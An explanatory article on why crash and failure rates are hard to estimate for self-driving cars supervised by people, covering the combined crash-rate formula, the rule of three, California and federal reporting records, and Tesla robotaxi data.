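# Why failure rates are hard to estimate for self-driving cars supervised by humans on public roads

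## Supervised cars on public roads and the rate to be estimated

In a supervised self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road, ready to take over when the software errs. That person, the supervisor, may be a paid test driver, an employee riding in a robotaxi, or the car's owner. The safety of everyone in and around the car depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the supervisor fails to correct it.

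SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but it is designed to need constant supervision by a person. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, and should manage without constant supervision. A prototype Level 4 car still carries a supervisor, but only during development, because nobody yet knows whether it can manage without one.

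### Three kinds of supervisor

Test drivers in developers' cars work under the most detailed rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a new set in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, within reach of the wheel and pedals, to monitor the road and the software, and to be able to take over immediately. Candidates need three years with a valid licence and an almost clean driving record, with no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The developer must then train them, with behind-the-wheel instruction from someone who knows the system and with practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The training must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the software.

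Some developers put two people in the car. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay, describes this practice, which Google pioneered. One person watches the road constantly, while the other mostly watches the software but looks up often and can shout a warning. The supervisor's performance is then the combined performance of both people.

The developer also keeps the records. Under the California rules, it must report each month how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode and every time a test driver took over in response to a system failure. It must also send the state its federal crash reports, and each car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

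A safety monitor in a robotaxi does much the same job with passengers aboard, sometimes with fewer controls. When Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its employees supervised from the front passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. A person in that seat can stop the car but can hardly steer it, and stopping doesn't help when only a swerve would avoid a crash. Tesla moved monitors behind the wheel as the service expanded onto highways, which Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators* attributes partly to new state regulations. The move may not have covered every car, since Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that the Texas monitors were still in the passenger seat in January 2026.

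The operating company trains its monitors and holds the logs. What it must disclose depends a good deal on how the state classifies the service. California treats Tesla's ride-hailing service as chauffeured transport, like a limousine firm, because every car the service runs in the state has a human driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*.

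Some cars are supervised by their owners. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the newest consumer systems, which the industry calls "L2++". The owner picks a destination and the car drives the whole way. The owner watches the road, with the wheel and pedals in reach, and must be ready to take control instantly. But owners usually need only an ordinary driving licence, and Nebot and Berrio Perez expect user training to become one of the main limits on safe use as these systems spread.

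Owners cannot count on a warning either. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driver displays, rates silent failures, which the car neither detects nor warns of, as at least as critical as failures in which the car alerts the driver. Most design research has studied failures with an alert. Test drivers also face silent failures, but they have been trained on the mistakes their car makes.

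For owner-supervised driving, the manufacturer holds nearly all the data, and it may not keep whole trips. The recorder in Rivian's cars, for example, selects "important, interesting events" to upload. California's monthly reports do not cover this driving, because the state's testing rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5. Federal crash reporting is broader, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that cover both driver-assistance systems and fully automated ones.

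### The combined crash rate

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as a single system. The total rate of failures on the road then includes a product: the rate at which the software fails, multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to rescue the situation. For crashes, the relation is:

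**combined crash rate = autonomy failure rate × miss probability + other crashes per mile**

The combined crash rate is the number of crashes per mile driven by the car and its supervisor together. The autonomy failure rate is the number of autonomy failures per mile driven with the software in control. An autonomy failure is anything the software does or fails to do that would lead to a crash or a dangerous situation if nobody intervened. For example, running a red light is an autonomy failure, but taking a wrong turn into a quiet street is not.

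The miss probability is the share of autonomy failures that the supervisor does not correct adequately in the time available. It differs from the share of time the supervisor spends distracted. A supervisor who looks away for 5% of a trip may still catch a failure that unfolds over ten seconds, and a fully attentive one may miss a failure that leaves half a second to react. Reacting in time but wrongly also counts as a miss.

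The last term covers the crashes that the product leaves out. Supervisors cause some of these, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was driving safely. Others are crashes that neither the car nor the supervisor could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

Take an invented car that fails once every 10,000 miles, with a supervisor who misses one failure in 1,000:

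1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The pair will have one crash per 10 million miles from this source. This rate is proportional to each factor, and people know less about the miss probability than about the other factor. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that a safety driver might miss one incident in 100, in 1,000 or in 100,000, but gives no single estimate. For the invented car, those values give one crash per million miles, per 10 million and per billion.

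According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, American drivers have about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. The invented pair's rate of one crash per 10 million miles looks about twenty times lower. That comparison favors the pair because its figure leaves out crashes not caused by missed failures, while the national figure includes them. But the average car is in crashes more often than 2.1 times per million miles, because the national figure counts a collision between two cars once and omits crashes that nobody reported to the police. The formula also treats every missed failure as a crash, though some would not cause one. An analyst can correct for that by counting only the failures that would have ended in a collision.

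Multiplying the failure rate by the miss probability is correct by definition when both describe the same car, supervisor and roads. It is no longer correct when an analyst takes the failure rate from one programme and the miss probability from another. The problem is worse because, as Koopman and Osyk argue, supervising gets harder as the software improves.

### Rates and the rule of three

A rate is the number of events divided by the miles in which they could have happened. Four failures in 200,000 miles is a rate of one per 50,000 miles. The miles have to be driven in the operating conditions the estimate covers, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which people use the software. Miles driven on dry motorways, for example, are poor evidence of the failure rate on city streets in the rain.

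A car whose true rate is one failure per 50,000 miles will average four failures in 200,000 miles, but it could easily have two or six by chance. An estimate should therefore include a range, and for safety the upper end matters most. The 95% upper bound is the rate above which the chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer, is less than 5%.

The awkward case, and a common one with rare events, is a count of zero. Dividing zero by the miles gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The rule of three gives a usable answer: no events in n trials puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n. If each trial independently has probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

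(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For ten trials it is 26%, while the rule gives 30%. By 100 trials the two nearly agree. Writing about small clinical trials, Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless just because limited data contain no adverse effects.

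The rule applies to both factors in the crash formula, the miss probability and the failure rate. Suppose an experimenter stages 300 failures and the supervisors catch every one. The miss probability could still be as high as one in 100. They would have to catch 3,000 in a row to support the figure of one in 1,000 in the invented example. For the failure rate, each mile is a trial, so after 50,000 miles without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/50,000, or about one failure every 17,000 miles.

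*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of different ages. For cars, the subgroup might be night driving. If only 5,000 of those 50,000 miles were at night, the bound for night driving is about one failure every 1,700 miles. Once an event occurs, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and after two events it rises to about 6.3. All of this assumes that p stays the same across all trials, but a software update halfway through can change it.

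### Who needs the number

Developers and regulators need this rate first to decide whether a supervised car should be on public roads at all, since other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares the arrangement to a learner driver with an instructor, and proposes ordinary drivers as the yardstick. If car and supervisor together crash no more often than an ordinary person in an ordinary car, the test exposes the public to about as much danger as pizza delivery does. That standard seems reasonable, but it has to be met at each level of severity. The essay lists separate rates for human drivers, including one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles and one fatality per 80 million. A test programme could match human drivers on police-reported accidents and still have a higher fatality rate.

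Koopman and Osyk want the developer to write a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case has to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and manages failures adequately, and that a person can supervise failures of that kind and frequency. California now asks for a description of a safety case with every application for a testing permit, including permits for cars with a test driver. The same question applies to consumer cars, which are already on sale, and Nebot and Berrio Perez likewise hold that a credible safety case must evaluate the human and the automation together.

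The other decision is when the car may drive without a supervisor, which requires knowing the autonomy failure rate on its own. Without a supervisor, every failure of the hypothetical car goes uncorrected, so crashes from autonomy failures rise a thousandfold, from one per 10 million miles to one per 10,000, even though the software is the same. An excellent record with a supervisor is therefore weak evidence about the car alone. Understanding Robots makes this point about Tesla's smooth rides in California, and adds that the most informative crash data come from large driverless services, which regulators are reluctant to allow before seeing such data.

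California approves self-driving cars in stages. Most developers must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before they may test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before full deployment. The DMV can also order a test driver back into the car. No other state requires a set number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

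Companies are making this decision now. Tesla began offering rides without monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026, at first in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By October, Understanding Robots counted 158 Tesla vehicles in Texas without pedals or a steering wheel. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Nuro, Lucid and Uber started supervised testing in December 2025 and removed the operator on 24 November 2026, according to De Boer's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*.

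An estimate that could inform such decisions takes six steps:

1. Collect the records of miles, crashes and disengagements (any switch from automated to manual control, started by the car or by the supervisor), and find out what they leave out.
2. Work out how many miles the estimate needs for the confidence wanted.
3. Replay the supervisors' takeovers on a computer and count the simulated contacts, the collisions that the replay predicts would have happened without the takeover. These feed the autonomy failure rate.
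4. Measure how often supervisors respond adequately in the time they have, which gives the miss probability.
5. Multiply the two, allowing for the effect of the failure rate on the supervisor's attention, and add the other crashes.
6. Redo the estimate when the software, the operating conditions or the supervisors change.

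## Finding the records and seeing what they leave out

An outsider who wants to estimate the combined crash rate in the United States has three public sources: California's reports on testing, the crash reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the safety reports that some companies choose to publish. Regulators designed the first two to monitor safety, and both regulators warn against using them to compare companies. NHTSA changed its rules in June 2025 and California changed its own in April 2026, so counts from before and after those dates do not measure the same things. These are the rules at the end of 2026:

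| Record | Who must report | What triggers a report | Miles given? | What a company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California system-failure reports | Developers testing Level 3–5 cars with a driver | A test driver takes over in response to a system failure | Yes, monthly for each car | Confidential business information, with a justification |
| California hard-braking reports | Developers testing Level 3–5 cars | The software brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Yes, as above | As above |
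| NHTSA reports, Levels 3–5 (California requires a copy) | Companies named in NHTSA's order | Software engaged within 30 seconds of a crash that causes a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a tow-away, hits someone outside a car, or does certain property damage | No | Software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative |
| NHTSA reports, Level 2 | Companies named in NHTSA's order | As above, but neither a tow-away nor property damage is enough | No | As above |
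| Companies' own safety reports | Nobody | Whatever the company decides to count | If the company wishes | Whatever it wishes |

### California's takeover reports

From 2014, developers testing in California had to report every year how far their cars drove and how often the test driver took over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that period. About 4.2 million of those miles had no driver aboard, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That leaves roughly 5 million supervised miles across all companies.

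Miles per disengagement is an unreliable measure of how often the software fails, because it also falls when a company moves its testing to harder streets or tells its drivers to take over sooner. Taking over sooner lowers the figure but makes the test safer. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated that the figure for the robotaxi developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The group presents the fall as a sign of unproven technology, but harder streets or more cautious drivers might also explain it. Nuro removed the operators from its Bay Area robotaxis in November 2026, so it must have judged the cars' readiness on other evidence.

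California's DMV abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports gave little insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Developers must now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. Commenters had asked for this measure, partly to spare companies the work of reporting harmless events.

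The new count should contain less noise, but it may also leave out many autonomy failures. Suppose the software sees a cyclist, wrongly predicts that she will stop, and drives on until the test driver brakes. No component has broken and the car has given no warning. One company might call the takeover precautionary and leave it out. Another might report it, because the definition includes "degraded" performance and the form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause. Each company makes this judgment itself, most often for silent failures, when safety depends entirely on the supervisor.

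Another clause now requires the company to report a system failure regardless of what a computer simulation predicts would have happened next. Google and Waymo have replayed disengagements in such simulations to find out which would have ended in a collision.

The monthly reports give the time, coordinates and plain-language cause of each failure, but they can leave out the software version, the car's speed and how many seconds the driver had to react. The California DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, and for the version number when it investigates an incident, but the monthly reports don't routinely include either. Without the version, nobody outside the company can tell whether ten failures came from one bad release or accumulated over a year of normal driving.

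The series also seems to have a gap. According to California DMV (2026), the last disengagement reports end in November 2025, and monthly reporting of system failures began on 26 August 2026. An analyst following one company would have no comparable count of takeovers for most of the months in between.

### California's other reports

Developers must file a new hard-braking report when the software slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The developer must give the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option, and its distance and closing speed. This should expose cars that brake for nothing, which matters because other drivers run into them. The California State Assembly cites an analysis in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes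 reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. But the reports cover only braking by the software, so they miss cases where it fails to brake and the test driver brakes instead. They also exclude streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

Since July 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to the developer, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices are one of the few official records of autonomy failures that cause no harm, such as running a red light at an empty junction, but they cover only failures that an officer sees.

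California has also changed its crash reporting. Developers testing there used to have ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death, and the state had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026, according to California DMV (2026). The state now takes their federal reports instead, so only crashes that meet the higher federal threshold have to be reported. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, companies in California must keep reporting under the order's June 2025 terms.

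These rules don't cover Level 2 cars unless the DMV decides, based on demonstrations, other agencies' reports or media coverage, that the cars are Level 3 or above.

### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's order dates from 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, so owners don't have to report anything.

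A prototype counts as Level 3–5 if the finished product is meant to drive itself, even with a safety operator aboard. A robotaxi with a monitor can therefore fall under stricter rules than a consumer car running similar software. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must report the serious crashes in the table within five days. They report lesser ones monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below $1,000, they must still report a crash if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. For example, a company must file a federal report if its robotaxi scrapes a bollard while parking, but may not have to if another driver taps the robotaxi from behind at a red light.

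A crash counts if the software was engaged, or someone tried to engage it, at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car's software shut down after a rounding error falsely indicated that it had lost the car's position, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A rule that counted only crashes with the software still driving would have missed this one. The 30-second window also includes some crashes that the supervisor caused alone, well after taking over. These belong in the combined crash rate, as "other crashes" in the formula, but an analyst who wants the autonomy failure rate has to remove them.

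Companies do not report miles under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, it rejected suggestions to add fleet mileage and near-misses. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning system for defects and that more data would mean more work for companies. It can still demand mileage when it investigates a particular manufacturer. NHTSA kept the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, so the rules could still change. For now, a failure that the supervisor corrected without a collision does not appear in the federal crash files.

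The Level 2 file also misses crashes that manufacturers never hear about. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer within minutes, but others send nothing, and the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about under-reporting.

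A report is also only the company's account. NHTSA wants reports quickly, and a company must file even when all it has is an unverified allegation. In 2026 the agency declined to require independent checks, though it compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. A crash in October 2023 made clear the danger of relying on a company's account. A driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and California revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began.

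Companies can ask NHTSA to redact three fields as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its software was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA asks companies to keep these requests narrow and does not promise to grant them. An estimate needs all three fields. The version identifies the software involved, the second field shows whether the crash belongs in the estimate, and the narrative may show whether the supervisor reacted late, wrongly or not at all. NHTSA itself removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

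Some counting errors come from the files themselves. One crash can appear several times because a company updates its initial report or because two companies hold different information about the crash. Companies have also filed Level 2 crashes as Level 3–5 and vice versa, and NHTSA is still correcting these errors. A third file holds reports missing the type of system that was on.

The federal files contain no mileage, so anyone calculating a rate must get the miles elsewhere, usually from the company. Companies that publish safety reports choose how to define a crash, which human benchmark to use and when to publish. Even an accurate report can be hard to compare with a federal count, because the two may cover different crashes on different roads.

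### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Combining these sources gives some evidence about Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes since the launch in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two crashes, in July and October, caused minor injuries, and the five most recent caused only property damage. Tesla did not offer rides without monitors until 22 January, so these crashes are evidence about the crash rate of the car and monitor together.

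Outsiders estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then:

800,000 / 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Even if the mileage is right, 14 crashes is a small sample, and the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about one per 37,000 miles. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives a figure of about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. At their observed rate, the robotaxis seem to crash almost nine times as often.

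That comparison is misleading mainly because the two figures count different things. The human figure omits crashes that nobody reported to the police, while the federal file includes a robotaxi crash even if the car only scrapes a post. At the human rate, 800,000 miles would produce 1.6 police-reported crashes. If police would have recorded only one or two of the fleet's fourteen crashes, the fleet crashed at about the same rate as human drivers. If they would have recorded ten, its rate was much higher.

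Counting only the two injury crashes gives one per 400,000 miles, one-seventh of the headline rate for the same cars and miles. This rate shouldn't be compared directly with rates of police-reported crashes, since police also record many collisions in which nobody is hurt. With only two events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one injury crash per 127,000 miles, so even if injury crashes were the right ones to count, the result would not show that Tesla's cars are safe.

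Most of the other crashes in the Level 3–5 file are minor too. Companies had reported more than 2,000 crashes in California, Arizona and Texas by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, but only 218 injury crashes and two deaths nationwide since 2021.

Other differences distort the comparison in both directions. The robotaxis drove in one city, while the human figure includes long stretches of motorway, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and this makes the robotaxis look worse. But a robotaxi also has a paid monitor watching for mistakes. With that help, it ought to do better than an ordinary driver, so merely matching the human figure would be disappointing.

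By November 2026 Tesla's count had reached 43 reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. The car was therefore moving at 1 mph or less in at least half of the reports that give a speed. This suggests that many of the crashes were minor but doesn't prove it, because a robotaxi waiting at a light has a pre-crash speed of zero even if a truck hits it at 40 mph. A low speed also doesn't show that the software wasn't at fault. The federal rules already exclude many low-cost collisions in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi, so in some of the slow crashes that remain, the robotaxi will have hit something itself.

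Dividing the 43 crashes by total mileage would not properly update the January figure, because the fleet has included cars without monitors since January. An analyst would have to sort both the crashes and the miles by whether a monitor was aboard. Tesla's reported driverless mileage is only part of the denominator.

Crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, are split between the Level 3–5 file and the Level 2 file because NHTSA sorts reports by the type of system the company says was engaged, not by car model. Even together, the two files can leave out Cybercab crashes, because a Level 2 crash has to be reported only if it is serious. If a Cybercab dents a parked car, Tesla must report the crash if it classes the system as Level 3–5, but need not if it classes the system as Level 2.

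The crash files also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Within weeks of the Austin launch, the public learned from videos that Tesla robotaxis had driven on the wrong side of the road and braked erratically, and NHTSA contacted the company about the incidents. Driving on the wrong side of the road is plainly an autonomy failure, but Tesla doesn't have to file a crash report for it unless there is a collision.

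### Billions of miles with owners at the wheel

Tesla's consumer systems have the opposite problem. Owners have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and navigates while the owner watches. Autopilot, an older and simpler system, adds more miles. Information about what happened during all those miles is scarce.

Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes in total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). That share alone is weak evidence about safety, because Tesla probably has more miles on such systems than any other manufacturer, as Lambert, a critic of the company, accepts. Tesla's cars also send back detailed data, so the company learns of crashes that a rival might miss. The total also includes crashes reported under different versions of the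 rules, since a tow-away no longer triggers a Level 2 report.

Tesla's redactions are harder to defend. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, and in virtually all of them also withholds the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Tesla claims this material is confidential business information, as NHTSA's order permits it to do, and competitors could in principle learn something from a narrative about how the system works. But General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota file the same form, redact almost none of their narratives, and evidently see little need for such protection.

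Lambert has tried to recover some of the missing information for fatal crashes. The public files still show the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time. Lambert converts the time to local time, looks for a matching crash in police statements and local news, and checks the vehicle and outcome. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three further matches from an ongoing investigation.

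The method can attach a name and a place to a redacted record. It works best for deaths, because newspapers cover them, but it cannot produce a rate. A match also does not show that the software caused the crash, since the system might have been on 20 seconds before impact and off at the moment of impact. The public often cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was running, so anyone who divides the number of these crashes by FSD's miles may be including Autopilot crashes.

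NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, which the public can't see, and says that Level 2 filings have informed numerous investigations. Its investigators can also ask for mileage and technical detail. This information helps the agency find defects, but outsiders can't use it to check the company's calculations until the agency publishes its findings.

Tesla's case for FSD is that cars travel farther between collisions with it engaged than the average American driver does. The figures cover billions of miles, so chance has little effect on them, and even a low rate of serious crashes can be measured well. Critics reply that the average American drives an older car, on a different mix of roads, and cannot hand the difficult parts to somebody else. If an owner switches FSD off before a confusing junction, that junction is left out of FSD's record. These objections weaken the comparison, but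 they do not show that FSD is less safe than human drivers.

A more basic limit would remain even if Tesla fixed all of that. Take two invented systems. The first fails once every 1,000 miles, and its owners miss one failure in 10,000. The second fails once every 100,000 miles, and its owners miss one failure in 100:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Both pairs crash once per 10 million miles from missed failures, so their public crash records would look the same. If the manufacturer removed the owner's supervision, the first system would crash a hundred times as often as the second. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the shared rate but would not help distinguish the systems. To do that, an analyst needs to know how often owners corrected the software, how attentive they were and which version was driving. Tesla does not publish this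 information.

### What a usable record would contain

A record that supported the whole calculation would need these fields:

- Miles with the software in control, divided by software version, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. California gets miles for each car and month, without these divisions.
- The kind of supervisor aboard for each of those miles: test driver, monitor, owner or nobody.
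- Every disengagement, with its time and place, the software version, and whether the car or the supervisor started it. Precautionary takeovers should stay in, with a label, so that an analyst can decide what to do with them.
- For each takeover, whether a collision would probably have followed without it, how severe it would have been, and how the company worked this out.
- The time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment when it was too late to act, with what the supervisor did in that time.
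- Measurements of the supervisor's attention during ordinary driving as well as before failures. Data from failures alone cannot show whether an inattentive moment was unusual.
- Autonomy failures that nobody corrected and that ended without a crash, such as a red light run at an empty junction. These are misses too, and a company would have to search its driving logs to find them.
- Every crash above one fixed threshold, whatever the automation level, with the damage, the injuries, the speeds of everyone involved and whether police took a report. An analyst could then pick out the crashes that match a given human benchmark.
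- An unredacted account of each crash that states what the software did, what the supervisor did and in what order.

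## Working out how much driving the estimate needs

Even a complete record is of little use if it covers too few miles. Rarer events take more miles to estimate, and the events people care about most are the rarest.

### The miles needed to measure deaths

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far fully self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves against human drivers. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. The rule of three gives the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher:

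3/n = 1.09/100,000,000, so n ≈ 275,000,000 miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If it were twice as safe, it would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail 78% of the time. A fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

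Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
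| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row are so large because a small improvement is hard to tell from chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so the gap of 25 is just big enough to detect reliably. A test of 5 billion miles would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

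The benchmark also varies by year and country. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a higher, more recent figure of one death per 74 million miles, or about 1.35 per 100 million. It puts the British rate at one per 192 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating these rates would take 222 million death-free miles for the United States and 576 million for Britain. The type of road matters even more. In Pennsylvania, the death rate on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

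Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before releasing their cars. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, but mostly after release. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, nearly the RAND minimum, though that minimum applies only to a record without deaths. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the record is already informative about them. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

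A developer still testing with supervisors has far fewer miles of data. All the test cars in California together drove roughly 5 million supervised miles in the last full reporting year, and at that pace they would need 55 years to reach 275 million.

### No injuries in three million driverless miles

Analysts can measure injuries sooner than deaths. In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report on its driverless robotaxis, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes in detail. From 22 January to 18 October the cars drove about 3.11 million miles with no safety employee aboard. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. For each of these, the 95% upper bound is the same:

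3/3,110,000 ≈ one per 1,040,000 miles

The usefulness of that bound depends on how often human drivers have such crashes. Tesla estimated this rate, and *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports that the company used local police data. The table compares the bound with Tesla's estimates and, for deaths, with the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Number expected from human drivers over 3.11 million miles | Robotaxis' upper bound as a multiple of the human rate | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
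|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0.33 | 0.01% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0.73 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 5.8 | 59% |
| Death | 0.034 | 88 | 97% |

The injury result is strong evidence, because even at the upper bound the robotaxis would have a third of the injury crashes that Tesla expects from human drivers. The absence of deaths provides almost no evidence. The clean record with pedestrians and cyclists is also weak evidence, because human drivers would more likely than not have matched it.

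An analyst could infer the death rate from the injury rate, but nobody knows whether the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for robotaxis as for human drivers. Human drivers in 2013 had about 70 reported injuries for every death. If the same ratio held for robotaxis, the bound on injuries would imply at most about one death per 73 million miles, which is still slightly worse than the human benchmark. Koopman and Widen doubt that minor crashes predict deaths accurately for self-driving cars, partly because every car in a fleet runs the same software. A faulty update or a power cut that darkens traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once, which would violate the rule of three's assumption that each mile is an independent trial.

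The result also depends on which injuries Tesla counts, because it includes only those from crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and one person went to hospital. Adding that crash would raise the upper bound to one per 656,000 miles, or about half of Tesla's human rate, assuming there were no others like it. That still looks good for the robotaxis, but the comparison is fair only if the human figure leaves out the same kinds of crash.

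Under-reporting may have the opposite effect. In the methodology notes for its supervised system, Tesla cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If the 9.1 crashes in the robotaxi comparison are only those that police recorded, the true figure for human drivers is about 13.

The cars also had some human help. Tesla rightly includes crashes in which a remote operator was assisting or driving the car, but remote operators may have prevented other crashes. The record therefore gives a bound on the failure rate of the car together with its remote support.

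The miles also don't cover all kinds of driving equally. More than two-thirds were in Austin, and according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), Tesla keeps the driverless service off highways. Only 113,000 miles were in rain. The upper bound for those miles is one injury crash per 38,000 miles, about nine times Tesla's figure for the average human driver, so the record can't show whether the cars are safe in rain.

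Three months earlier, the same kind of claim was based on much less evidence. Tesla told investors in July that its driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" included every injury, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate was one per 127,000 miles. At Tesla's own benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

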